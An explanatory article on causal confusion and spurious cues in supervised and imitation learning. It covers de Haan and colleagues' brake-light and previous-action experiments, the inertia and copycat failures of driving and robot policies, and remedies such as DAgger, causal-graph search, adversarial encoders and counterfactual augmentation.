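# Causal confusion and spurious cues in learning decisions from labelled examples, and counterfactual augmentation as a remedy

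## Causes and spurious cues in labelled examples

Causal confusion occurs when a machine-learning system trained on examples of situations paired with the right decisions learns to rely on a feature that accompanies a decision but isn't the reason for it. Training examples often contain such features. A system that relies on one will score well on new examples of the same kind, but fail where the feature no longer predicts the right decision. Researchers have found the problem in driving policies and text classifiers, and more recently in robots that take instructions in ordinary language. One remedy, counterfactual augmentation, adds copies of the training examples, changed just enough to need a different decision.

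### Learning from labelled examples

Most such systems are built with supervised learning. Developers collect a training set in which each input, such as a film review or a chest X-ray, has a label giving the answer they want from the system. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers test the model on held-out examples, which they drew at random from the same collection and did not use in training.

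Behavioural cloning is supervised learning in which the label is an expert's action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe it as learning a mapping from each observation in the recorded demonstrations to the expert's action at that moment. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and the action an amount of steering or braking. The learned mapping, called a policy, then drives the car, though the demonstrations it was trained on don't include the expert's reasons for each action.

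A cause here is a feature whose change would change the correct label or the expert's action. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with that label or action in the training data but does not cause it. For example, a pedestrian in the road is a cause of braking, while a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes is a spurious cue. Causal confusion occurs when a learned policy fails because it treats a spurious cue as the cause of the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues also call this "causal misidentification".

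Many cues are predictive because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even though neither causes the other. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that predicts a diagnosis from patients' records. The records come from several hospitals, which differ in how often they see the condition and how their staff write. Writing style therefore correlates with the diagnosis, so the classifier gives weight to formatting marks, and its accuracy drops at a new hospital. Something very similar has happened with images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and did reasonably well using the hospital's pneumonia rate alone.

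In behavioural cloning, the recent past has the same role as the hospital. The previous situation and the previous action affect both everything in the present observation and what the expert does next. Any trace of the previous action in the observation therefore tends to predict the next one.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Intervening on a feature means setting it to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to take. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. While the gauge works, its reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the boiler pressure does not change. The probability of y among cases where x happened to occur is written p(y | x), and the probability of y when someone makes x occur is written p(y |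 do(x)). If x is the gauge reading and y is the boiler pressure, p(y | do(x)) equals p(y).

Suppose two hospitals contribute equally many records. At one, 80% of patients have the condition and every record opens with a standard header. At the other, 10% have it and no record has the header. Among records with the header, the probability of the condition is 80%. If we then paste the header into every record, nobody's health changes, but the probability among records with the header falls to 45%, the average of the two hospitals' rates. The two probabilities differ because readers could originally use the header to identify the hospital, and pasting it into every record removes that link.

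De Haan and colleagues model any change in the situations a deployed policy meets as an intervention on those situations, so a policy that works under every such change has to get p(action | do(situation)) right. They prove, under mild assumptions, that this requires knowing which features cause the expert's actions. In general, no number of recorded demonstrations is enough to identify those features, because demonstrations provide only p(action | situation).

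### Why held-out accuracy hides the error

Held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a spurious cue predicts the label there too. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy task, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could tell them apart by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and all three rules do equally well on held-out pictures. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. They call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it works on data like the training data but fails on out-of-distribution data, which are test examples from a different source or situation.

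In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in working systems for medical imaging and language. They trained models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a network's starting parameters. The models scored alike on held-out data but behaved differently on tests aimed at particular weaknesses. In such cases the data are not enough to identify the right rule, and which rule a model learns depends on chance. A worse problem arises when the spurious cue improves the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink reflects the surgeon's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on that data has to use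 it, and selecting models by held-out accuracy favours those that rely on the ink.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use, with the correct response to each input unchanged. Moving the stars is one example. Behavioural cloning itself causes covariate shift, because the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. A single mistake can take the policy into situations the expert never demonstrated and lead to more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visited can make up to T²ε mistakes when it acts for T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that allows a mistake at every step, whereas independent errors would total one on average.

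### Why training prefers the cue

One reason training can settle on a spurious cue even when the cause is available is that the cue may predict the label better. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled cases with two equally common labels. The cause determines the label, but the record of it contains errors, so a rule using the recorded cause is right in 960 cases. A rule using the cue is right in 980. If the two rules' errors are independent, both are right in about 941 cases, only the cue rule in 39, only the recorded-cause rule in 19, and neither in one. Giving a model both features does not help here, because when they disagree the cue is right about twice as often. Training therefore produces a rule that uses the cue, with a held-out accuracy of 98%. If the cue then becomes random in use, accuracy falls to 50%, while the rule using the recorded cause would still have scored 96%.

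Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, derive the same effect for linear regression. In their model, a hidden confounder drives both a causal feature and a non-causal one, and only the causal feature affects the outcome. The regression puts all the weight on the causal feature when that feature is measured perfectly, but measurement error in it shifts weight to the non-causal feature. With every coefficient and variance in the model set to 1, the weights on the causal and non-causal features are 1 and 0 without measurement error, and 0.6 and 0.2 when the error also has variance 1. They approach 0 and 0.5 as the error grows without limit. Text itself contains no measurement error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the text imperfectly, which has much the same effect.

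A network can also learn a cue that predicts the label less well than the cause does, if the cue is easier to compute. Standard training tends to find simple functions in preference to complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data to measure this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A single threshold on one number in each input predicted the label correctly 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only with a boundary made of six pieces. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Randomising the simple number reduced accuracy to about 50%, while randomising all the others made no difference. Yet the same networks reached 100% when the simple number was absent from training, so they had the capacity and the data to learn the better rule.

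Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it. When they made a less reliable feature more available by scaling it up, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse. In images, larger objects are more available, which may be why image classifiers so often rely on the background.

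*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves, for one simple case, that a network can learn a spurious cue instead of the true rule. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input almost always agrees with the label. A two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce error on small batches of examples, learns the third input exponentially fast. Once the network gets most cases right by a wide margin, little error remains to drive further learning, so the true rule stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% where the cue agrees with the label and to zero where it does not. The proof requires the share of disagreeing cases to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary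 evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the cue.

Researchers have not settled how general the bias is. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and every network they trained ignored the vehicle. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do attend to the vehicle in this test, so the neglect is not inherent to neural networks. The training algorithm also matters. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained with Muon, an alternative to SGD, learned several features at once, which helped when a spurious pixel was bright and hurt when it was faint.

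Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that more data helps only up to a point. They treat learning as compression. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, but only once, whereas an inaccurate rule adds bits for every example. With few examples, the simple cue gives the shortest total description. With more, an accurate rule based on the causes does, because its accuracy saves more bits than its complexity adds. With more still, the learner may switch from the causes to elaborate cues that reveal which source an example came from, and these fail at a new source.

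### Adding flipped copies

We can add to each of the 1,000 cases a copy with the cause and the label flipped and the cue unchanged. The recorded cause flips too, so it predicts the label correctly on a copy whenever it did on the original. Because the cue doesn't change with the label, it is right only on copies of the cases where it was wrong before, which is 20 copies out of 1,000.

| Rule | Originals | Flipped copies | All 2,000 cases | In use, with a random cue |
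|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the recorded cause | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The cue is now useless even as a supplement to the recorded cause, which is right in 96% of cases whether the cue points to the right label or the wrong one. About 22 randomly chosen copies would have been enough to make the recorded cause more accurate than the cue, though a network that favours the cue because it is simple might need many more.

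Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is a training set enlarged with minimally edited, relabelled copies of its examples. In the best-known instance, people rewrote film reviews to reverse their verdicts. Kaushik and colleagues liken this editing to an intervention on the cause, since each example then appears with the cause set both ways, but they admit that extending the argument from a linear model to real text is speculative. The argument also assumes that the editor knows which feature is the cause and can change it without changing the cue.

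### Letting the learner act

DAgger (dataset aggregation), introduced by Ross and colleagues, collects corrective examples from the learner's own behaviour. The learner first trains on a recording of the expert performing the task. It then acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. A policy that follows a spurious cue will eventually reach situations where the cue and the expert disagree, and the expert's labels there provide evidence against the cue. Ross and colleagues prove that, where the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the resulting policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to T instead of T². However, DAgger needs an expert who can label new situations on demand, and de Haan and colleagues point out that it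 may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations a half-trained policy would reach. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still describes DAgger as a "general but expensive remedy", and the family of failures it addresses as a "standing hazard of imitation learning".

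## A brake light in the picture: the 2019 causal confusion experiments

De Haan and colleagues introduce causal confusion with two imagined driving policies, identical neural networks trained by behavioural cloning on the same demonstrations. Policy A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Policy B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the demonstrations well, but on the road B brakes for pedestrians, while A brakes only when the light is already on. Policy A drives worse despite having more information, which de Haan and colleagues treat as the characteristic symptom of causal confusion.

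A made-up example shows why a policy can learn to rely on the light. Suppose a camera records 1,000 frames, during which the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes ten errors, or 99% accuracy. When the policy drives the car, however, its own braking controls the light. The light is off at the start, so the policy doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never stops.

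Ordinary overfitting, in which a large model memorises its training examples, would show up in held-out demonstrations, but this failure does not. De Haan and colleagues point out in a 2018 workshop version of the study that A drives worse than B even when both have the same training error.

### The causal graph

The study describes the situation with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. At each moment the policy observes n features and the expert takes an action. Only some features are causes of the action, with arrows leading to it. The confounder is the recent past (the previous features and action), which has arrows to all the current features. It influences the current action through the causes, such as the pedestrian, so the brake light correlates with that action although no arrow connects them.

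Once the learned policy is driving, the previous action comes from the policy instead of the expert. This changes how the light relates to the right action, but the pedestrian is still as good a reason to brake. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that the learner observes every variable in this graph, so the failure is covariate shift and not confounding.

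Each feature either has an arrow to the action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. Some statistical methods choose among graphs using recorded data alone. A widely used one, the PC algorithm, would test here whether a feature still carries information about the action once the recent past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The two causes, position and velocity, shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action. The previous action, a spurious cue, shared 0.654 bits, so the strength of the correlation did not distinguish it from the causes. Given the recent past, the three figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, and the algorithm would classify none of the features as a cause.

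The test fails because the simulator calculates each new position and velocity exactly from the previous ones and the previous action, so the current features add no information to the recent past. Real tasks often have features that are just as predictable, such as the unchanging frame of the car in a driver's view. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the learner has to intervene.

### Adding the previous action to the input

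To produce causal confusion on purpose, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard control tasks. Two were MountainCar and Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. The other three were the Atari video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, which the policy played from pairs of consecutive screen images. Successive actions tend to be alike in such tasks, so the previous action predicts the next one, much as the brake light does.

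In the "confounded" version of MountainCar and Hopper, the input included the previous action as an extra number. In the confounded games, the previous action was a digit drawn in a corner of the screen. The "original" version of the games had no digit. In the original version of MountainCar and Hopper, a random number replaced the previous action to keep the input the same size. The experts were policies that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). For each task, the researchers then trained networks of identical design on the same demonstrations, using between 100 and 5,000 examples for MountainCar and up to 800,000 for the games.

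As the number of demonstrations grew, the original policies approached the expert's reward. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The 2018 version of the study also included Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, where the confounded policy did not improve at all with more data.

Validation error, the error on held-out demonstrations, did not reveal this. De Haan and colleagues describe it as near zero for all the policies, although the plotted validation losses for Pong range from roughly 0.5 to 1.75. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original policy but also a lower reward. The May 2019 preprint gives its reward as −4.0, meaning that it lost by about four points, while the original policy won by 15. A developer who chose between them by validation loss would have picked the worse player. De Haan and colleagues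 believe the same thing happens outside such constructed tests, and cite driving policies that drove worse when their input included their own recent history.

### Training one network for every set of causes

The proposed remedy begins by training a policy for every possible set of causes. A mask, G, is a list of n ones and zeros, with a one for each feature the policy may use. MountainCar has three features (position, velocity and the previous action), so it has eight masks, and the right one is 110. Hopper has 14 features, of which three describe the previous action, and therefore 16,384 masks. Training a separate network for each would be very slow, so de Haan and colleagues train a single network f, which gives a policy π for each mask:

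π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X ⊙ G multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask, which sets the hidden features to zero. The network also takes the mask as input, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero. In the MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released, the network therefore takes six numbers, three for the masked features and three for the mask. During training, the program repeatedly draws a random mask, with all 2ⁿ equally likely, and adjusts the network to predict the expert's action from the remaining features. After training, setting the mask to 110 gives a policy that uses only position and velocity, and 001 gives one that uses only the previous action.

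Training does not reveal which mask is right. In the 2018 version, de Haan and colleagues tried ranking the masks by how well they explained the demonstrations. On MountainCar, the right mask came second to 111, which includes the spurious cue, though it came first when they added a preference for fewer causes. On Hopper, the right mask ranked 743rd out of 16,384, well above average, but the top masks all included the cue. In the final study, starting from such a ranking gave little advantage over treating all masks as equally likely.

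### Choosing a mask by running policies

In what de Haan and colleagues call policy execution mode, the learner tries out masks by acting. It runs one masked policy for an episode, which is a complete attempt at the task, and records the return, which is the total reward. It doesn't need to know the reward at each step. Trying every mask is impractical when there are many features, so the method gives each feature a weight and assigns each mask a score that is linear in its entries:

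score(G) = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b

The program draws each mask with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. Because the score is a sum, this is the same as including each feature i independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)). All the weights start at zero, so each feature initially has an even chance of being included. After every episode, the program refits the weights by linear regression on all the masks and returns so far. At the end, it selects the mask with the highest score, which contains exactly the features with positive weights.

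Suppose the eight MountainCar policies earned the following invented returns. Each step subtracts one point, and an episode ends after at most 200 steps.

| Other features in use | Previous action hidden | Previous action visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | −200 | −200 |
| Position | −190 | −200 |
| Velocity | −150 | −180 |
| Position and velocity | −120 | −170 |

When each mask has one result, a feature's weight is the average return of the policies that use it minus the average return of those that don't. The weights are 12.5 for position, 42.5 for velocity and −22.5 for the previous action, so the method selects the mask 110.

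The linear score needs only 15 numbers to cover Hopper's 16,384 masks, but it assumes that each feature helps or harms by the same amount whatever else the policy uses. De Haan and colleagues consider this reasonable because they keep only the single best mask. But if the previous action helped a little whenever a cause was missing, and did harm only when all the causes were present, its average effect could be positive and the method would wrongly keep it. This risk is smaller because in later episodes the program mostly draws masks that contain the features with high weights so far.

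### Choosing a mask by asking the expert

In expert query mode, the learner asks the expert what to do in a small number of situations. It first acts using a mixture of all the masked policies and records the situations it reaches. It then calculates how much the masked policies disagree in each one:

D(X) = average over G of KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))

Here π_mix is the mixture, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The expert labels only the situations with the highest disagreement. The program can then score any mask by how well the policy using that mask predicts those labels, without further acting. It fits the same linear formula to these scores.

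The expert's answer helps to choose between two policies only where they disagree. If a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is already on, a policy that follows the pedestrian and a policy that follows the light will both brake. If the pedestrian has just stepped out and the light is still off, only the first policy will brake, and a single answer from the expert is evidence against the policy that follows the light. DAgger uses the expert's answers to retrain the policy, while this method uses them only to choose among existing policies, which takes far fewer answers.

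A conference reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper asked whether the policies with wrong masks might agree with one another. If most of them chose the same wrong action, the disagreement score could be low in the situations that would have distinguished the right mask, and the expert would never label those situations.

### How far the remedy helped

De Haan and colleagues compared their method with dropout, DAgger and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Dropout used the same mask-trained network, but with all the features visible when the policy acted. GAIL trains an additional network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the learner when that network fails.

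On MountainCar and Hopper, running masked policies brought the reward close to that of the original policies within tens of episodes, and the researchers confirmed that the search had selected the right mask. Dropout improved on the confounded policies but remained well below the search. GAIL did as well as the search on Hopper, but only after about 1,500 episodes. The researchers did not run it on MountainCar, because standard versions can't handle a choice among a few fixed actions. GAIL's rewards were much the same with and without the previous action in the input, so it did not suffer from causal confusion. One reviewer suggested that this is because a policy that relies on the wrong cause ends up in different situations from the expert, and GAIL's additional network detects the difference.

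Expert queries also identified the right mask on both tasks, using fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar and at most about 140 on Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. However, the policies selected by expert queries got lower rewards than those selected by running policies, and on Hopper they also did worse than GAIL did with 1,500 episodes.

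The games required an extra step. The method works only if each feature represents one thing, so that a mask can hide a spurious cue and leave the causes visible, and single pixels are not features of that kind. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They used a type called a β-VAE, which encourages each number to represent a separate aspect of the image. They judged by eye how many numbers a good reconstruction needed, and in the preprint used 30 for each game, which allows about a billion masks. The preprint gives these rewards after 1,000 episodes of search:

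| Policy | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 15.0 | 39.5 | 80.9 |
| Confounded images | −4.0 | 30.5 | 24.8 |
| Original, through the autoencoder | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Confounded, through the autoencoder | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Confounded, after the search | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Confounded, with dropout | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

The fairest comparison is among policies that used the autoencoder. On UpNDown, the autoencoder itself reduced the original policy's reward from 80.9 to 54.5. The search recovered about 96% of the reward lost when the previous action was added to the input on Pong, and about half on Enduro. On UpNDown, it did better than the policy trained without the previous action, which is possible because the search selects masks by reward and so can also discard features that harm play for other reasons. Dropout used no reward from the games,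 so comparing it with the search is somewhat uneven.

De Haan and colleagues also checked what the search had discarded in Pong. They took an encoded screen, replaced the numbers outside the selected mask with random values, and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit for the previous action changed or became unreadable. When they used a random mask that hid the same number of values, the ball and paddles changed as well.

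Expert queries did not work on the games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to reward. Two quite different policies can both play perfectly, so a policy may often differ from the expert without playing worse.

### Separated and mixed features

In reply to the reviewers, the researchers tested how much the method depends on separate features. They applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, which turned each one into a blend of position, velocity and the previous action. The rotation preserved all the information, but no mask could remove the previous action without also removing part of the position and velocity.

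| Method | Separated features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|
| Running policies (30 episodes) | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries (20 queries) | −140 | −165 |

With mixed features, the car needed about eight more steps to leave the valley when the search ran policies, and about 25 more when it used expert queries. A learned encoding can be good enough in a task this simple. In the 2018 version, de Haan and colleagues used an autoencoder to encode the confounded MountainCar inputs as ten numbers, and the search still raised the reward to the level of a policy trained on the original inputs.

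Later researchers had less success on harder tasks. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried the method on simulated robots whose policies received the two most recent observations. After 100 interactions it scored 145 on Hopper, against 293 for plain behavioural cloning, and it did no better than cloning on the other three robots where they could run it. They could not run it on Ant or Humanoid because the observations contained too many numbers. Wen and colleagues blame the autoencoder, which did not separate the features.

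*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a similar result on 27 Atari games, again with the previous action drawn on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, the mask-trained policy without any search had a median score of 36.2%, against 44.1% for plain behavioural cloning. This is weak evidence about the complete method, since de Haan and colleagues attribute most of its benefit to the search. Adding 100 episodes of search on six of the games improved the scores only slightly, but the 2019 preprint used ten times as many, so a longer search might have done better. The autoencoder was again a problem. Policies trained on its output predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the researchers also trained the autoencoder to predict actions.

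### What the tests left open

De Haan and colleagues added the spurious cue themselves in all five tasks. They acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in "somewhat simpler synthetic settings" and leave realistic ones to future work. One reviewer asked whether the lesson was just to leave previous actions out of the input. That would work in these tasks, but only because the researchers knew what the cue was, and often nobody does. The 2021 Atari paper reports a cue in the ordinary version of Pong that no one had planted. A policy trained on normal screens relied on the displayed score to predict the expert's actions and played badly whether or not the score was visible, while a policy trained with the score hidden played well in both cases.

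Both ways of choosing a mask also need more than behavioural cloning does. Running policies requires a reward, and it means letting policies act when most of them are wrong. A reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper questioned whether that would be safe outside a simulator, and also doubted that experts could answer the queries reliably. Putting a driver into a particular situation on demand is difficult even when it isn't dangerous, and a driver who only hears the situation described has to guess what they would do.

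Some later methods avoid these requirements. The 2021 Atari paper proposes hiding whole objects at random during training, so that the policy can't depend too heavily on any one of them. This needs no reward, expert or trial episodes, and it raised the mean score on the 27 confounded games from 73.2% to 105.6%. But it does not try to identify which objects are causes, so the policy can still use a spurious cue. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for the causes but intervene only on the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that influences the expert. It still needs separated features, and they applied it to only two simple control tasks, CartPole and Reacher. According to Guo and colleagues, writing in November 2026, each known form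 of causal confusion has needed its own remedy or costly expert queries, and no one has shown that a remedy for one form works on another.

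## Policies that repeat the last action: stopped cars and robot corrections

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to their policies' inputs. In ordinary driving data, a car's speed already reflects what the driver has just been doing, as does any pair of successive camera frames.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in the CARLA simulator. Each network received one camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left". It needed the speed because a single image doesn't show whether the car has to speed up or slow down.

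In the recorded driving, a car that has stopped usually stays stopped, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The simulator records ten frames a second, so if the expert waits 20 seconds at a red light, about 200 frames show zero speed, and the expert presses the throttle only in the last one. The rule "if the car is stopped, stay stopped" is right 199 times out of 200 without using the traffic light. A policy that has learned this rule will stop for a red light and stay stopped when the light turns green. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

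Speed is also a real cause of what a driver does, so hiding the speedometer from the policy is not a good remedy. A driver who brakes for a bend at 60 km/h doesn't have to at 15 km/h. The policy's mistake is to give speed too much weight in one kind of situation.

To measure such failures, the researchers built a benchmark called NoCrash, in which a car drives 25 routes with no traffic, regular traffic and dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car arrives in time without a collision. An automated expert, which had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian, supplied 100 hours of demonstrations in one town. Most of the networks trained on 10 of those hours. The hardest tests took place in a second town, in weather absent from the training data.

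The researchers counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They report that these failures became more common as the training data grew. On empty streets in the new town with new weather, the network trained on 10 hours of driving ran out of time in 4% of runs, and the one trained on 100 hours did so in 42%. However, a car can also run out of time for other reasons. In the new town with familiar weather, the share of runs that timed out fell from about 13% to 8% with the larger dataset. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the harm from more data to a lack of variety, because most extra hours of driving repeat a few common situations and the rare moments that contradict the rule then have less influence on training.

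Their remedy gives the network a second task, which is to predict the car's speed from the image alone. The two tasks share the layers that process the image, so those layers have to pick up visual signs of speed, such as free road ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The hope is that the policy then depends less on the speed reading. These are the percentages of successful runs with and without the extra task:

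| Traffic | Training town, without | Training town, with | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction helped in every condition, though by only two points in regular traffic in the new town. The table counts all kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from cars restarting. Some cars still stopped for good, and Codevilla and colleagues say speed prediction is "not a final solution".

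Reducing inertia can also increase collisions, since a policy that accelerates more readily will hit more cars. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) therefore measured both failures in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. Their system compresses a bird's-eye view of the road into 128 numbers and keeps those whose past values improve a forecast of the expert's speed, a test known as Granger causality. Two numbers passed, and a small network uses them to set the car's speed. Compared with earlier methods, the system reduced inertia failures by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. However, the test is only guaranteed to find the true causes if the 128 numbers include everything that influences the speed, and a compressed image probably doesn't.

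### The copycat problem

A single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, or what has just disappeared behind a lorry. Several recent frames can supply this information, but a policy given them may drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a simulated driving test by Wang and colleagues, who trained one policy with history and one without. Adding history improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error on held-out demonstrations, from 0.989 to 0.834. But in the simulator, the distance driven fell from 269 to 145 and collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

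Wen and colleagues attribute such results to the policy copying the expert's previous action. The policy can infer that action from the difference between two successive frames, and the expert usually repeats it. They call this the copycat problem, and expect it wherever successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the policy can infer past actions from its inputs. Inertia is the same failure in a stopped car, where the policy repeats the action of staying still.

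The researchers tested for copying on six simulated robots, whose policies received the two most recent sets of joint positions but no velocities. A policy that mostly repeats itself should be predictable from its earlier actions alone, so they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first for the experts and then for the cloned policies. The clones were easier to predict on all six robots. The clone's prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid.

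Clones that were much more predictable than their experts also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. This evidence is weaker because there were only six robots, and falling over may itself make a robot's actions predictable. But some failures were easy to recognise, such as the few clones of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, that never started to move.

The remedy is to remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation. One network, the encoder, turns the two observations into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next action from that list. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the same list, and the encoder's training penalizes accurate predictions by the adversary.

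The previous and next actions are so alike that removing everything about the previous one from the encoding would also remove what the policy needs to predict the next. Wen and colleagues solve this by giving the adversary the correct next action. Suppose a car is waiting at a red light. The next action is to brake, and the adversary can already predict from this that the previous action was also to brake, so the encoder gains nothing by hiding the evidence for braking. When the light turns green, the next action is to accelerate, which makes the previous action harder to predict. If the encoding reveals the previous action, training changes the encoding to hide it. In symbols, the encoder maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ), the uncertainty that remains about the previous action aₜ₋₁ given the encoding eₜ and the next action aₜ. The complete method also adds noise to the encoding and penalises it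 for carrying more information than necessary.

The average rewards were as follows:

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |

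A second observation helped on five of the six robots even without the remedy, so copying the last action does not always cancel the benefit of history. The remedy brought Ant and HalfCheetah close to their experts but made little difference to Humanoid. On most of the robots, it did roughly as well as DAgger with 100 expert queries, although it used none. With 1,000 queries, DAgger did better on most of them.

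On Hopper, adding the adversary without the noise raised the policy's reward from 293 to 683, but made its error in predicting actions from held-out demonstrations about ten times as large.

Unlike the search over causal graphs, this method needs no expert queries or trial runs, but the developer has to know in advance that the previous action is the cue. It also worked much less well on camera images, where Wen and colleagues describe the improvement as not yet significant.

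### Predicting the change in the action

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant for images that doesn't need an adversary. One network, the memory, receives the current frame and the six before it and learns to predict how much the expert's action changes from one moment to the next. A second network outputs the action, using the current frame and the memory's internal features. Training the second network doesn't change the memory, so it can't turn the memory back into a record of past actions.

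In about 69% of the driving data, the action hardly changed. Copying the previous action predicts the next one well in those cases, but it doesn't help predict the change. To predict the change, the memory has to capture whatever in the scene makes the expert brake or pull away. Chuang and colleagues prove that a memory that predicts the change well must contain at least a certain amount of information about the next action beyond what the previous action provides.

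They tested the method on NoCrash with the speed reading removed, so the policy could judge its own speed only from the frames. In dense traffic in the training town, a policy with one frame completed 13.1 runs on average, one with plain history 34.1, and the new method 52.0. The adversarial method completed 31.2, fewer than plain history. DAgger completed 42.7 after 150,000 expert queries. A method that gives extra training weight to moments when the expert's action changes completed 41.9, almost as many as DAgger.

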